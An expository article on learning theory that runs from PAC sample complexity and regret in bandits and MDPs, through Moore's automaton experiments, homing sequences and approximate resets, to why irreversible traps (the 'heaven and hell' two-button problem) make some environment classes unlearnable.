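# Limits on learning an unknown world from one run: traps, resets and sample complexity

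## What does it mean to learn an unknown world?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much experience a learner needs before it can predict or act well. The learner may be a program, an animal or a person; theorists describe it only by what it observes and what it does. Much of the field deals with learners that have no influence over the examples they receive. A learner that must live in the world it is studying has a harder task, because its actions determine which facts it sees, its mistakes harm it, and it may have only one life. A demanding standard for such a learner is that it should do nearly as well, over its whole life, as someone who knew that world from the start.

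### Learning from examples

The simplest setting has no actions. A learner receives examples, each with a correct yes-or-no label, and looks for the rule behind the labels. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a now-standard way to judge such a learner, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A rule is approximately correct if it mislabels at most a small fraction ε of new examples from the same source. The learner succeeds if it finds such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ. As lecture notes from the University of Illinois explain, the learner may return an imperfect rule even when a perfect one exists, and it may occasionally fail altogether. The definition allows some error because a finite sample can miss rare cases, and some chance of failure because an unlucky sample can be thoroughly unrepresentative.

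Sample complexity is the amount of experience that a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. For a finite hypothesis class H, meaning a finite set of rules that the learner treats as possible, a short counting argument gives an upper limit. Slides from the University of Wisconsin trace the result to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues, and notes from the Indian Institute of Science set out the proof in a few lines. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule matches the label of one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it matches all of m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The class holds at most |H| bad rules. The chance that any of them survives all m examples is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

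m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ).

Any learner that picks a rule consistent with this many examples meets the PAC standard, as lecture notes from Princeton University state the theorem.

With 1,000 candidate rules, a permitted error of ε = 0.05 and a permitted chance of failure of δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × ln(20,000), or about 198 examples. A million candidates would raise it only to about 336, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Cutting δ tenfold, to 0.005, adds about 46 examples to the original 198, while cutting ε tenfold instead raises the total to about 1,980.

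The argument assumes that one of the 1,000 rules is exactly right. Without that assumption, the learner has to estimate each rule's true error rate from its error rate on the sample, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. By the bound in the Indian Institute of Science notes, about 2,120 examples, still a modest number, are enough to bring all 1,000 estimates within 0.05 of the true rates, again with 95% probability.

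These numbers are so small because the examples arrive independently, whatever the learner currently believes, and a wrong guess during training does no harm. A learner that acts has neither advantage.

### Learning while acting

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the running example of a bird in front of three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, either seeds fall out of a feeder or nothing happens, and each lever has its own fixed probability of releasing seeds. (Infra-Bayesianism is a recent theory of learning for worlds too complicated for the learner to model in full; the definitions here come from the older, classical theory.) Reinforcement learning is the general study of problems like the bird's. As Murphy (2024) describes them in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses actions, an environment responds with observations, and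 the agent tries to maximise its expected total reward.

The environment is the unknown world, defined formally as a function that takes the history so far and the learner's next action and returns a probability for each possible observation. For example, a lever might be certain to give a reward unless the bird stepped on it last time, in which case the probability is one half. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing the learner's action after each history. "Always choose Lever 3" is a policy, though a poor one if the bird doesn't know what Lever 3 does. The reward is a number, here between 0 and 1, that measures how good each step was.

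Many results concern a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. A board game is close to this, since the position on the board usually contains everything that matters about the earlier moves. The levers form an even simpler environment called a bandit, which has effectively one state, so the learner's actions don't change the rewards of later actions. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.

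Any environment becomes an MDP if each complete history counts as a state. But histories only get longer, so the learner never visits the same state twice and cannot use one visit to prepare for the next. Learning results for MDPs depend on extra structure, such as a small number of states that the learner keeps revisiting.

It remains to specify how long the learner lives. The horizon is the number of steps over which its rewards count. If life has no fixed end, the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so theorists usually multiply the reward at step n by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The factor has a natural reading as a chance of survival. Suppose the bird lives through each step with probability γ and does not know when it will die. Counting from step 0, it is alive to collect the reward at step n with probability γⁿ, and it can expect to live for

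1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) steps.

*Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) calls this quantity the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ = 0.99, 1,000 when γ = 0.999 and a million when γ = 0.999999, so the learner's life gets longer as γ approaches 1. To compare lives of different lengths, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average of the rewards and keeps it between 0 and 1.

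### Regret

The usual measure of a learner's performance is its regret: the reward it can expect to lose compared with the best policy for the true environment. In symbols,

Reg(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ and V*(μ) is the highest total that any policy could expect there. The best policy has full knowledge of the probabilities but no foresight about chance events. It is the policy of a bird that knows Lever 1 pays 60% of the time and has no idea whether the next step on it will pay.

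Both policies start at the first step. A learner that reaches a bad state is therefore still compared with a policy that might never have gone there, even if the learner does as well as possible from then on.

In a fixed environment, lowering regret amounts to raising expected reward, but regret is a more informative measure of learning. A reward of 0.3 per step may be excellent where rewards are scarce and poor where they are plentiful, so the raw figure tells an observer little about learning. Regret has a fixed target. According to *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), a reasonable algorithm should drive its average regret to zero. Total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the horizon. For example, a learner that loses √n units of reward over n steps has lost about 32 units after a thousand steps, or 3.2% of the most it could have earned, and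 1,000 units after a million steps, or 0.1%. If it instead lost a tenth of a unit at every step, its loss would stay at 10%.

The longer a learner lives, the smaller the share of possible reward it can lose to a fixed period of exploration. Suppose a learner facing a bandit with two levers tries each lever 50 times, then commits to the one that gave more reward. Each of these 100 trial pulls can lose at most one unit of reward. The trial period therefore loses at most 10% of the possible reward in a life of 1,000 pulls, and at most 0.01% in a life of a million. Discounting gives similar figures, since the first 100 steps carry about 9.5% of the total weight when the discount factor γ is 0.999, and about 0.01% when it is 0.999999.

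A fixed trial period is still not quite enough. If the levers pay 60% and 50% of the time, the worse one will come out ahead after 50 pulls of each in roughly 16% of cases. The learner then loses an average of a tenth of a unit on every later pull, so its expected loss from choosing wrongly is about 1.6% of the maximum reward, however long it lives. Lengthening the trial as the life gets longer, but more slowly, solves this. A learner that spends n^(2/3) of its n pulls on trials would make 100 trial pulls in a life of a thousand and 10,000 in a life of a million. The longer trial takes up only 1% of the longer life, and the chance of picking the wrong lever falls below one in a billion. Levers with closer payouts are harder to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one also loses less reward. More refined policies keep total regret to the order of √n even in the worst case, and no policy can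 improve on that order across all such bandits.

### Learnable classes

A policy can do well in one environment without learning anything. For example, "always pull Lever 1" has zero regret wherever Lever 1 is best. Because the learner does not know which environment it is in, it must do well in every member of its hypothesis class, the set of environments it treats as possible. A hypothesis class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every member of the class as γ approaches 1. (Regret here uses the scaled total between 0 and 1, so it is already an average.) The policy may depend on the length of life, as the length of the trial period did above, but not on the true environment. Regret may shrink quickly in one environment and extremely slowly in another, since the definition sets no common rate.

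Every class of bandits is learnable. The proof in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a policy much like the one above. The learner usually pulls the lever with the best average so far, but occasionally tries the others, at a rate that falls towards zero. Without these trials, a few unlucky pulls at the start could make the learner abandon the best lever permanently. An infinite class whose members can be listed one by one is also learnable if every finite subset of it is, because the learner can start with a few hypotheses and prepare for more of them the longer it expects to live.

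Some classes are not learnable, and irreversible mistakes are the classic reason. Even when a class is learnable, learning it guarantees nothing about worlds outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a learner that has two actions, one of which always incurs a loss while the other never does. The learner takes the losing action for as long as its observations alternate perfectly between two values, then switches permanently to the other action. In a bandit, perfect alternation almost never lasts more than a few steps, so the learner has negligible regret in every bandit and counts as having learned the whole class. In a world where the observations alternate forever, which no bandit would produce, it takes the losing action forever. The essay concedes that the example is contrived, but the example still shows that low regret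 inside a class need not carry over to worlds outside it.

### Averaging over a prior

A learner may also have views about which environments are more likely. Its prior is the probability it gives to each environment before it has any experience. Bayesian regret is the average of its regrets across the class, weighted by the prior:

BayesReg(π) = Σ P(μ) · Reg(π, μ).

The Bayes-optimal policy minimizes this average, or equivalently maximizes expected reward under the prior. A policy can do well on average and still do badly in some environments, which could matter a lot for a learner that lives in only one. In the long run, this difference disappears under mild conditions. If the class is countable (its members can be listed) and the prior gives every member a positive probability, then Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1 exactly when regret goes to zero in every environment.

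Regret is never negative, so an environment with prior probability p contributes at most the whole average, and its own regret is at most BayesReg/p. If the average goes to zero, so does the regret in each environment. Conversely, for any ε > 0, some finite set of environments holds at least 1 − ε of the prior probability. Over a long enough life, the regret in each of these becomes small, and the remaining environments add at most ε to the average because regret never exceeds 1.

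Because of the division by p, this implies little about how quickly the learner learns. A Bayesian regret of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 in an environment with a prior probability of one in a thousand, but guarantees nothing in an environment with a prior probability of one in a million. The argument also depends on countability. If a lever's payout rate could be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior would give each exact rate a probability of zero, and average regret could vanish while the learner failed at some particular rate.

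So a Bayes-optimal learner with such a prior will learn any countable class that is learnable, because some family of policies brings the average regret down to zero and the Bayes-optimal policies do at least as well. If the class is not learnable, the learner can still be Bayes-optimal, but its regret will fail to vanish in at least one world in the class.

### Knowing and acting

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, defines an agent as having learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Regret measures learning in this sense, rather than in the everyday sense of coming to believe a fact for good reasons.

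A learner can predict well but act badly, or the reverse. Suppose early bad luck persuades the bird to abandon the better of two levers. It keeps pulling the worse one, and its estimate of that lever's payout becomes very accurate. Everything it predicts about its own future is correct, but it still loses reward at every step because it is wrong about the lever it no longer pulls. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a general construction of this kind, using pairs of environments that behave identically as long as the learner follows one particular policy, so no amount of experience under that policy shifts the odds between them.

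A bird that has settled on the better lever, by contrast, may never find out whether the other pays 50% of the time or 45%. Judged by regret, it has nothing left to learn, because the answer wouldn't change what it does. This definition fits poorly with curiosity and with learning facts that don't affect reward. But it does account for timing. If a bird discovers the better lever with one pull left, its belief is correct, but it has already built up almost all of its regret.

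## What can repeated runs reveal that a single run cannot?

A learner may be unable to find out how its world works in a single run, even if that is its only aim and it has no reward to lose. The classic results on this concern machines that the experimenter cannot open. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can infer about such a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. His machines are finite automata. Each has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and input determine its next state. Chance plays no part, so if the experimenter fails to learn something, the cause is not an unlucky sample.

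### A known machine with an unknown past

Moore's best-known example has four states. Calude and Calude (2002) draw it as a diagram in *Automata*. The table below describes the same machine, with two buttons for the inputs and a lamp for the output.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button A | Next state after button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
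| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter has this table and wants to know only which state the machine was in at the start. If the lamp is on, the answer is state 4. If it is off, three candidates remain, and for any two of them there is a test that tells them apart. Pressing A lights the lamp from state 1 but not from state 2. Pressing B lights it from state 3 but not from state 1. Either button separates state 2 from state 3.

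No single test separates all three states, because every test must begin with either A or B. If the first press is A, the machine goes to state 4 from both state 1 and state 3. In both cases the lamp is off before the press and on after it, and nothing later can differ, because the machine's future depends only on its present state. If the first press is B, states 1 and 2 merge in the same way, since both lead to state 3. If the lamp lights after B, the machine must have started in state 3, but no single run can prove that it started in state 1.

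With two copies of the machine, both in the same unknown state, the experimenter can identify that state by pressing A on one copy and B on the other. If only the first lamp lights, the starting state was 1; if neither lights, it was 2; if both light, it was 3. One machine with a reset would work equally well, because resetting it is as good as having a fresh copy. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* uses the term "multiple experiment" both for tests that need several copies and for tests that need a reset.

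A small change to the machine makes the limit milder. Suppose the lamp is on in state 3 instead of state 4. If it is off at the start, the candidates are now 1, 2 and 4, and pressing A moves the machine around these three states without lighting the lamp. Only pressing B gives information, and the first press of B sends two of the three candidates to state 3, where they can no longer be told apart. The experimenter can choose which candidate stays separate by pressing A a different number of times before B. If B comes first, the lamp stays off only if the machine started in state 4. If B follows one press of A, the lamp stays off only if the start was state 1, and if B follows two, only if the start was state 2. So the experimenter can test for any one of these starting states, but that test may make it impossible to test for the others. Calude and Calude distinguish this case from Moore's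 original, which has no such test for state 1.

Moore borrowed the word "Gedanken" (thought) from physics, and Calude and Calude compare his theorem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which measuring a particle's position disturbs its velocity. They note that the comparison fails because Moore's machine is in one definite state, which anyone could see by opening it, whereas assuming such a hidden definite state in quantum mechanics leads to a contradiction. Moore's experimenter is limited only by having to press a button to learn anything.

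The limit also doesn't prevent the experimenter from predicting future behavior. If the lamp is off and stays off after the experimenter presses B, the experimenter knows that the machine is now in state 3 and can predict its response to any further sequence of presses. The experimenter still doesn't know whether the lamp would have lit if the first press had been A, but could find out by pressing A first in a second run from the same start.

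Even when one run can identify a machine's starting state, doing so may take far longer than finding its current state. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the number of inputs needed to identify the starting state of a machine with r states can grow roughly as 3^(r/6), which is about 90 million for 100 states. Finding the current state of a known machine takes at most (r − 1)² inputs, or 9,801 for 100 states.

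### An unknown machine

In Moore's second result, the experimenter does not have the table, only a sealed machine of unknown design and as many copies of it as desired. Moore proved that for any finite set of tests, some other machine would give exactly the same results but differ from the real one in a way that a further test could show.

Suppose the real machine is the four-state one above, and the longest test on any copy had 1,000 presses. A larger machine with a hidden counter could behave the same way for 1,000 presses, then keep its lamp on for two steps in a row before returning to its start. The four-state machine never does this, but both machines would give the same results in any test of up to 1,000 presses. A longer test would rule out this larger machine, but another with a long enough counter would still match the results.

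Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that finite observation can establish a lower bound on the number of states a system has, but never an upper bound. He adds that this does no harm to ordinary scientific practice, since an experimenter can still build a model from the states seen so far and use it to design the next test. Moore's theorem rules out only the conclusion that the model is complete.

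Repeated runs can completely determine a machine's responses if the experimenter knows an upper limit on its number of states. In a machine with r distinguishable states, for any two states, some test of r − 1 inputs will tell them apart. Two rival machines with at most n states each can be treated as one machine with at most 2n states, in two unconnected halves, so if they respond differently from their starting states, some test of 2n − 1 inputs will show it. For n = 4 and two buttons, there are 2⁷ = 128 sequences of seven presses. An experimenter who tries them all, resetting the machine before each, will know how it responds to sequences of any length. The limit has to come from outside the experiment, like the hypothesis class in learning theory.

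Without resets, the experimenter needs another assumption. Consider a machine that has two doors leading out of its first state. Button A leads through one door and button B through the other, and neither can be opened from the far side. After one press, the experimenter can study one room for as long as the run lasts and will never learn anything about the other. Moore therefore assumed that the machine was strongly connected, meaning that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. (A communicating MDP is the counterpart with chance and rewards. A room with no way back need not be a trap, which also requires a permanent loss of reward. The second room may be just as pleasant as the first.)

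The two assumptions together make a single run sufficient, because the experimenter can proceed by elimination. The experimenter lists every machine with at most n states, paired with every state it might now be in. Whenever two remaining pairs would respond differently to some sequence of presses, the experimenter performs that sequence and rules out at least one of them. The list is finite, so eventually all the remaining pairs would respond identically to every future sequence. In a strongly connected machine, every state can be reached from the present one, so those responses cover the whole machine. In the machine with two doors, the remaining pairs would match in the room the experimenter had entered but could differ completely in the other.

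This method is unworkable in practice because the list grows too quickly with the number of states. It has about four million entries for four states, two buttons and a lamp, and more than 10⁵⁹ for twenty states.

### Homing sequences

A faster method identifies a machine's current state without needing to know its earlier state. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, gave the first provably efficient algorithms for learning an unknown automaton without a reset. A homing sequence is a sequence of inputs whose outputs determine the machine's final state. In Moore's machine, a single press of B is a homing sequence. If the lamp stays off, the machine is now in state 3; if it turns on, the machine is in state 4; if it turns off, the machine is in state 2. This is weaker than a reset because the final state varies with the starting state, but the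 learner can recognise when it has returned to the same state.

The algorithm builds on one that Dana Angluin designed for learners with a reset. Her learner keeps a table in which each row stands for a sequence of inputs that leads from the start to some state, and each column stands for a further test to perform from there. Each entry records the output at the end of the test. If two rows differ, their sequences must lead to different states. The learner extends the table until it describes a complete candidate machine, then shows the candidate to a teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a sequence of inputs for which the candidate predicts the wrong output. The learner then uses the counterexample to extend the table and repeats the process.

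Filling in each entry requires a return to the start. *The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms* (Schapire, 1991) explains how a homing sequence can serve this purpose. The learner keeps a separate table for each output the sequence has produced, and treats the state reached after that output as the table's start. Moore's machine would need three tables, for "off, off", "off, on" and "on, off". After each homing sequence, the learner makes the next entry in the matching table. Every attempt therefore adds to some table, whereas a learner that waited for one chosen output might hardly ever see it recur. A machine with n states needs at most n tables, and the learner finishes when any one of them yields a correct candidate.

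The learner doesn't know a homing sequence in advance. It begins with the empty sequence, in effect assuming that the present output already identifies the state. If its candidate sequence gives the same outputs on two occasions but a further test x then gives different results, the machine must have been in two different states, so the candidate was not a homing sequence. The learner appends x to it, discards its tables and starts again. Each extension separates states that the old sequence had confused, so at most n − 1 extensions are needed.

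Sometimes a false homing sequence produces a table with more than n different rows but no visible contradiction. Two of those rows must belong to the same state, and they differ because the learner was mistaken about where the tests began. If the learner picks two rows at random and repeats one of the tests that separated them, it exposes the mistake with probability at least 1/(n(n + 1)), so a modest number of attempts will almost certainly find it. If n is unknown, the learner can guess a value and double it when necessary.

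The learner ends up with a correct machine without any prior limit on the number of states. This is consistent with Moore's second theorem because the teacher, by confirming a candidate, gives the learner a guarantee that no finite set of observations could provide. Schapire suggests that a robot could do without a teacher by using its candidate to make predictions until one fails, then treating the failure as a counterexample. This would correct a wrong model if the robot ever met a failure, but it would never confirm that a model was right.

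Like Moore, Schapire assumes that the machine is strongly connected. He says this loses little generality, because a learner without a reset will eventually enter a strongly connected part of the machine that it can't leave, and the algorithm will then learn that part correctly. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the rest of the run, but the learner can't go back to explore other parts of the machine.

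### Learning without a teacher

Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, replace the teacher with an assumption about how easy the machine is to explore. The cover time is the number of random steps needed to visit every state with probability at least one half, from any starting state. Their learner walks at random for about this long before each attempt at a homing sequence, so that it eventually reaches every state and finds any mistakes in the sequence. With high probability, after one unbroken run, it can predict the machine's response to any further inputs. Its running time is polynomial in the cover time.

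The learner must be given an upper bound on the cover time at the start, and cannot efficiently estimate one itself. A machine with a single state and a lamp that is always off has a cover time of 1. A combination lock whose lamp lights only after one particular long sequence of presses looks the same until the learner enters that sequence. As in Moore's second theorem, only outside information can rule out a different machine that would produce the same observations.

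Ron and Rubinfeld also show how much a reset helps when observations are unreliable. Suppose each reading of the lamp is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. A learner with a reset can repeat the same walk many times and take the majority reading at each step. Without a reset, the learner first has to establish that it is back in the same place, using readings that may themselves be wrong. Ron and Rubinfeld solve this by having the learner repeat a sequence of inputs in a loop, but their method is considerably more complicated than a majority vote.

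They mention another difficulty, which is how to define learning. With resets, the PAC standard applies directly because the examples are walks drawn from a fixed distribution, each beginning at the start. They knew of no natural counterpart for a learner with one run, which has no supply of fresh walks on which to count mistakes. They therefore required that learner to be exactly right about everything that could follow.

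### Approximate resets when chance is involved

Homing sequences require a deterministic machine. If the same inputs can lead to different states, the outputs may never reveal which state the machine is in. The standard model for such worlds is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the learner cannot see. The learner receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) presents a substitute for a reset that works in every connected POMDP with finitely many states.

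A learner can make its previous position irrelevant, without discovering it, by acting at random for long enough. The probability that it ends up in any given state then hardly depends on where it began. Shuffling a deck of cards works the same way. The dealer doesn't know the resulting order, but the order before the shuffle no longer matters. Each such period of random action brings the learner close to the same fixed distribution over states. If one period at least halves any initial difference between two distributions, ten periods reduce it by a factor of at least 1,024.

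Random actions alone do not always erase the effect of the starting state. Imagine a world with two states that alternate at every step, whatever the learner does. After 1,000 steps the learner is certain to be back where it began, and taking more steps would not remove this dependence on the starting state. Even-Dar and colleagues add fictitious "stay" moves, which the learner counts but does not perform. In the alternating world, the learner could toss a fair coin and act only on heads. After one toss it is equally likely to be in either state, wherever it began. The stay moves work by making the number of real steps random, so the learner does not need to be able to stand still.

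This approximate reset lets the learner compare policies fairly, because each trial begins from nearly the same distribution. In each phase, the learner tries out short policies, shuffling after every trial, and then uses the best one, still shuffling between uses. It then moves on to a phase with longer policies. The shuffling continues throughout but takes up a shrinking share of the time, and the learner's average reward approaches the best possible.

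A more efficient version estimates the probability of each observation after each short history. The experience it needs does not depend on the number of hidden states, but grows exponentially with how long the best policy takes to approach its long-run average, so substituting for resets can still require a lot of experience. Jafarnia, Jain and Nayyar (2022), in *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs*, later studied learning in one endless run for the easier case in which the learner already knows how observations depend on the hidden state.

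Connection is essential here because a random walk forgets its starting state only if it can reach every state from every other. If the world has two closed regions, a learner in one can never reach the other, however long it walks at random. Even-Dar and colleagues acknowledge that the learner could then hope, at most, to do as well as possible in one of the regions.

### A coin drawn once from a bag

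A learner that can't choose its actions may still learn a lot from one run. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) gave efficient algorithms for a learner that only follows a random walk through an automaton, provided that the outputs are typical of a random assignment to the states. But passive observation has its own limit, which a bag of coins illustrates.

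Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. Somebody draws one coin and tosses it forever, and an observer sees only the tosses. The observer will soon know which kind of coin it is. If 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the evidence favours the 70% coin by a factor of (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion to one.

The same tosses give little information about the bag. Suppose a second observer thinks the share of coins in the bag that are of the 70% kind is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Once the tosses have shown that this coin is of the 70% kind, the observer should be 90% confident that the share is 90%. A million more tosses will leave that confidence unchanged, because they give no information about how the coin was chosen. If the observer instead made ten separate draws and nine of the coins turned out to be of the 70%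 kind, the odds in favor of the 90% share would be 9⁸, or about 43 million, to one.

The observer also cannot tell from one run's tosses that the coin came from a bag. Over many draws from the half-and-half bag, the first and second tosses are correlated. A head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 58%, because it makes the 70% coin more likely. A single run does not show this correlation, because its tosses are independent tosses of one coin.

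The example is a case of the ergodic decomposition theorem. A random process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time. It is ergodic if, in addition, the long-run frequencies in a single run match those probabilities. The tosses of one particular coin are ergodic. Drawing a coin and then tossing it repeatedly is stationary but not ergodic, because heads has a probability of 50% before the draw, while its frequency settles at either 30% or 70%. By the theorem, every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, called its ergodic components. Each run starts in a randomly chosen component and never leaves it. An endless run therefore reveals the probabilities of its own component but gives only one sample from the mixture.

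Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. Cosma Shalizi and Aryeh Kontorovich argue in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) that a theory of prediction should measure a learner's errors relative to the component that its run is in. By that standard, not knowing what is in the bag does no harm, because the bag has no further influence on the tosses. It does harm if someone draws another coin or the observer wants to know whether the first one was unusual.

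For a random walk, strong connection plays the same role as having only one kind of coin in the bag. A random walk on a finite, strongly connected set of states has a single ergodic component, so its long-run frequencies are the same wherever it starts. A walk that can end up in either of two closed regions has at least two components, and one run shows the frequencies in only one of them. A passive observer sees whichever region the walk happens to enter, but a learner that chooses its own actions may determine the region itself, by going through one of two doors before it has any evidence about what lies behind either.

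## Why can no learner succeed in every world that has irreversible mistakes?

Suppose one of those two doors leads to a good life and the other to a bad one. The learner can only guess which is which, and it can never make up for a wrong guess. This example proves that no learner has low regret in every world. Theorists usually describe it with two actions instead of two doors, and call it the problem of heaven and hell.

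### The two-button argument

The learner has two buttons, A and B, and might be in either of two environments. In environment 1, pressing A first gives a reward of 1 at every step, while pressing B first gives a reward of 0 at every step. In environment 2, the buttons are swapped. Later presses have no effect. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains an early version of this pair.

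Before the first press, the learner has seen nothing in either environment, so it must press A with the same probability p in both. The best policy for either environment earns 1 at every step. In environment 1, the learner earns the same with probability p and otherwise earns nothing, so its average regret is 1 − p. In environment 2, it earns nothing with probability p. Therefore

Reg(π, μ₁) = 1 − p and Reg(π, μ₂) = p.

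The two regrets add up to 1 for every value of p, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Regret therefore cannot go to zero in both environments, and no class that contains both is learnable.

The learner can identify its environment from the first reward, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

### Randomness, computing power and time

A learner that never randomises has p equal to 0 or 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, over a life of m steps, such a learner loses m units of reward in one environment and nothing in the other. Tossing a fair coin lowers the worst-case regret from 1 to 1/2, which is the best possible. That 1/2 is an average over tosses, and in any one life the learner still loses either everything or nothing.

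*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) averages over the environments instead. If the two are equally likely, no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2 in a life of T steps, even if it knows everything about the problem except which button is which. Every policy has a 1/2 chance of pressing the wrong button, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and the criterion gives the learner no reason to prefer either button. If the learner has grounds to think environment 1 is nine times as likely as environment 2, it should press A, which lowers its Bayesian regret to 0.1T, though it still loses everything if it is in environment 2.

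More computing power does not help either, because the proof makes no assumption about how the learner arrives at p. The standard example of a learner with unlimited computation is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which starts with a prior over all computable environments and maximises its expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that any deterministic policy of this kind fails in the environment where its first action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. AIXI's prior includes that environment, which is simple and computable, but gives it too little weight to change AIXI's choice.

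A longer life does not help the learner. In a bandit, a trial period takes up a smaller share of a longer life, but with the two buttons a single trial can lose the reward for the whole life. A learner that tosses a coin expects to lose 500 units in a life of 1,000 steps and 500,000 in a life of a million. Discounting does not help either, since the scaled regret is 1 − p or p for every value of γ.

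Adding a third button that lets the learner wait, without reward or new information, does not remove the regret. If the learner eventually chooses A with probability p and B with probability q, its regrets in the two environments are at least 1 − p and 1 − q. These add up to at least 1, because p + q cannot exceed 1. If waiting instead gave a reward of 0.8 per step, a learner that waited forever would have a regret of only 0.2 in either environment. No strategy could do better in the worst case, so the worst-case regret would still not go to zero.

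### More buttons

If only one of k buttons is good, there are k possible environments, one for each position of the good button. The learner's probabilities of choosing each button as its first press add up to 1, so at least one button has a probability of 1/k or less. In the environment where that button is the good one, the learner's regret is at least 1 − 1/k. This is 90% of the possible reward for ten buttons and 99.9% for a thousand. Choosing uniformly at random achieves this bound.

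The number of buttons matters far less if the learner can try again. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* also describes a learner with N possible outputs, of which one is always correct and the rest always wrong. Whatever order the learner tries them in, some environment makes it fail N − 1 times. With a thousand buttons, it may therefore lose 999 steps, which is about 0.1% of a life of a million steps, compared with 99.9% if the first wrong press is final.

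The odds are much better when only one of k buttons is bad. Under any policy, there is some button that the learner presses with probability at least 1/k, and that button could be the bad one, so the worst-case regret is at least 1/k. For a thousand buttons this is only 0.1%, but a longer run doesn't reduce it, and such risks accumulate. If the learner has to make 1,000 choices in a row, each among a thousand new buttons, one of them fatal, no policy can guarantee a chance of survival above 37%.

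In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define a learner's payoff at each step as its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The learner aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A low average risk does not ensure that this probability is high. For example, a risk of 1/√T per step in a life of T steps goes to zero as T grows, but in a life of 10,000 steps it is 1% per step, and the learner will almost certainly not survive.

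### What counts as a trap

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces a linear lower bound on regret. For some constant c > 0, the learner's total regret over n steps is at least about c·n for large n, whatever it does after reaching the state. Its average regret per step therefore stays at about c or more, however long it runs.

A trap can be milder than hell. If the best policy earns 1 per step and the learner has entered a region where it can never earn more than 0.9, then c is 0.1, and the learner will lose about 100 units in 1,000 steps and 100,000 in a million. A state where the learner is stuck without reward for 1,000 steps and then gets out is not a trap, because the loss stops growing. Heaven in the two-button problem isn't a trap either, although the learner can never leave it.

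Kosoy's formal version, for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, applies to actions. Let V⁰(s) be the highest average reward, in the limit as γ approaches 1, that any policy can expect from state s. Let Q⁰(s, a) be the same quantity when the learner first takes action a. An action avoids traps if

Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s),

and otherwise it destroys long-run value equal to the difference. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leaving the learner with no reward forever, but is otherwise harmless, and another action would keep the learner at a reward of 1. The risky action has a Q⁰ of 0.99 where V⁰ is 1, so it fails the test even though it usually does no damage.

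The test compares actions with the best one available, so it does not count bad outcomes that nobody could have prevented. If every policy eventually ends in the same barren state, reaching that state does not count as a mistake.

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) similarly distinguishes irreversible actions from temporary losses, which must grow more slowly than the length of the learner's life. The distinction is sharp only as the lifespan grows without bound. A delay of 1,000 steps takes up 0.1% of a million-step life but all of a 1,000-step life, so for a learner with a fixed lifespan the difference is one of degree.

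### Why the problem lies in the class

Each of the two environments contains a trap, but each is trivial to learn on its own, because a learner that knows where the trap is can avoid it. "Always press A" has zero regret in environment 1, and "always press B" has zero regret in environment 2. The learner fails because it must use one policy for both environments, and the right action in one is disastrous in the other.

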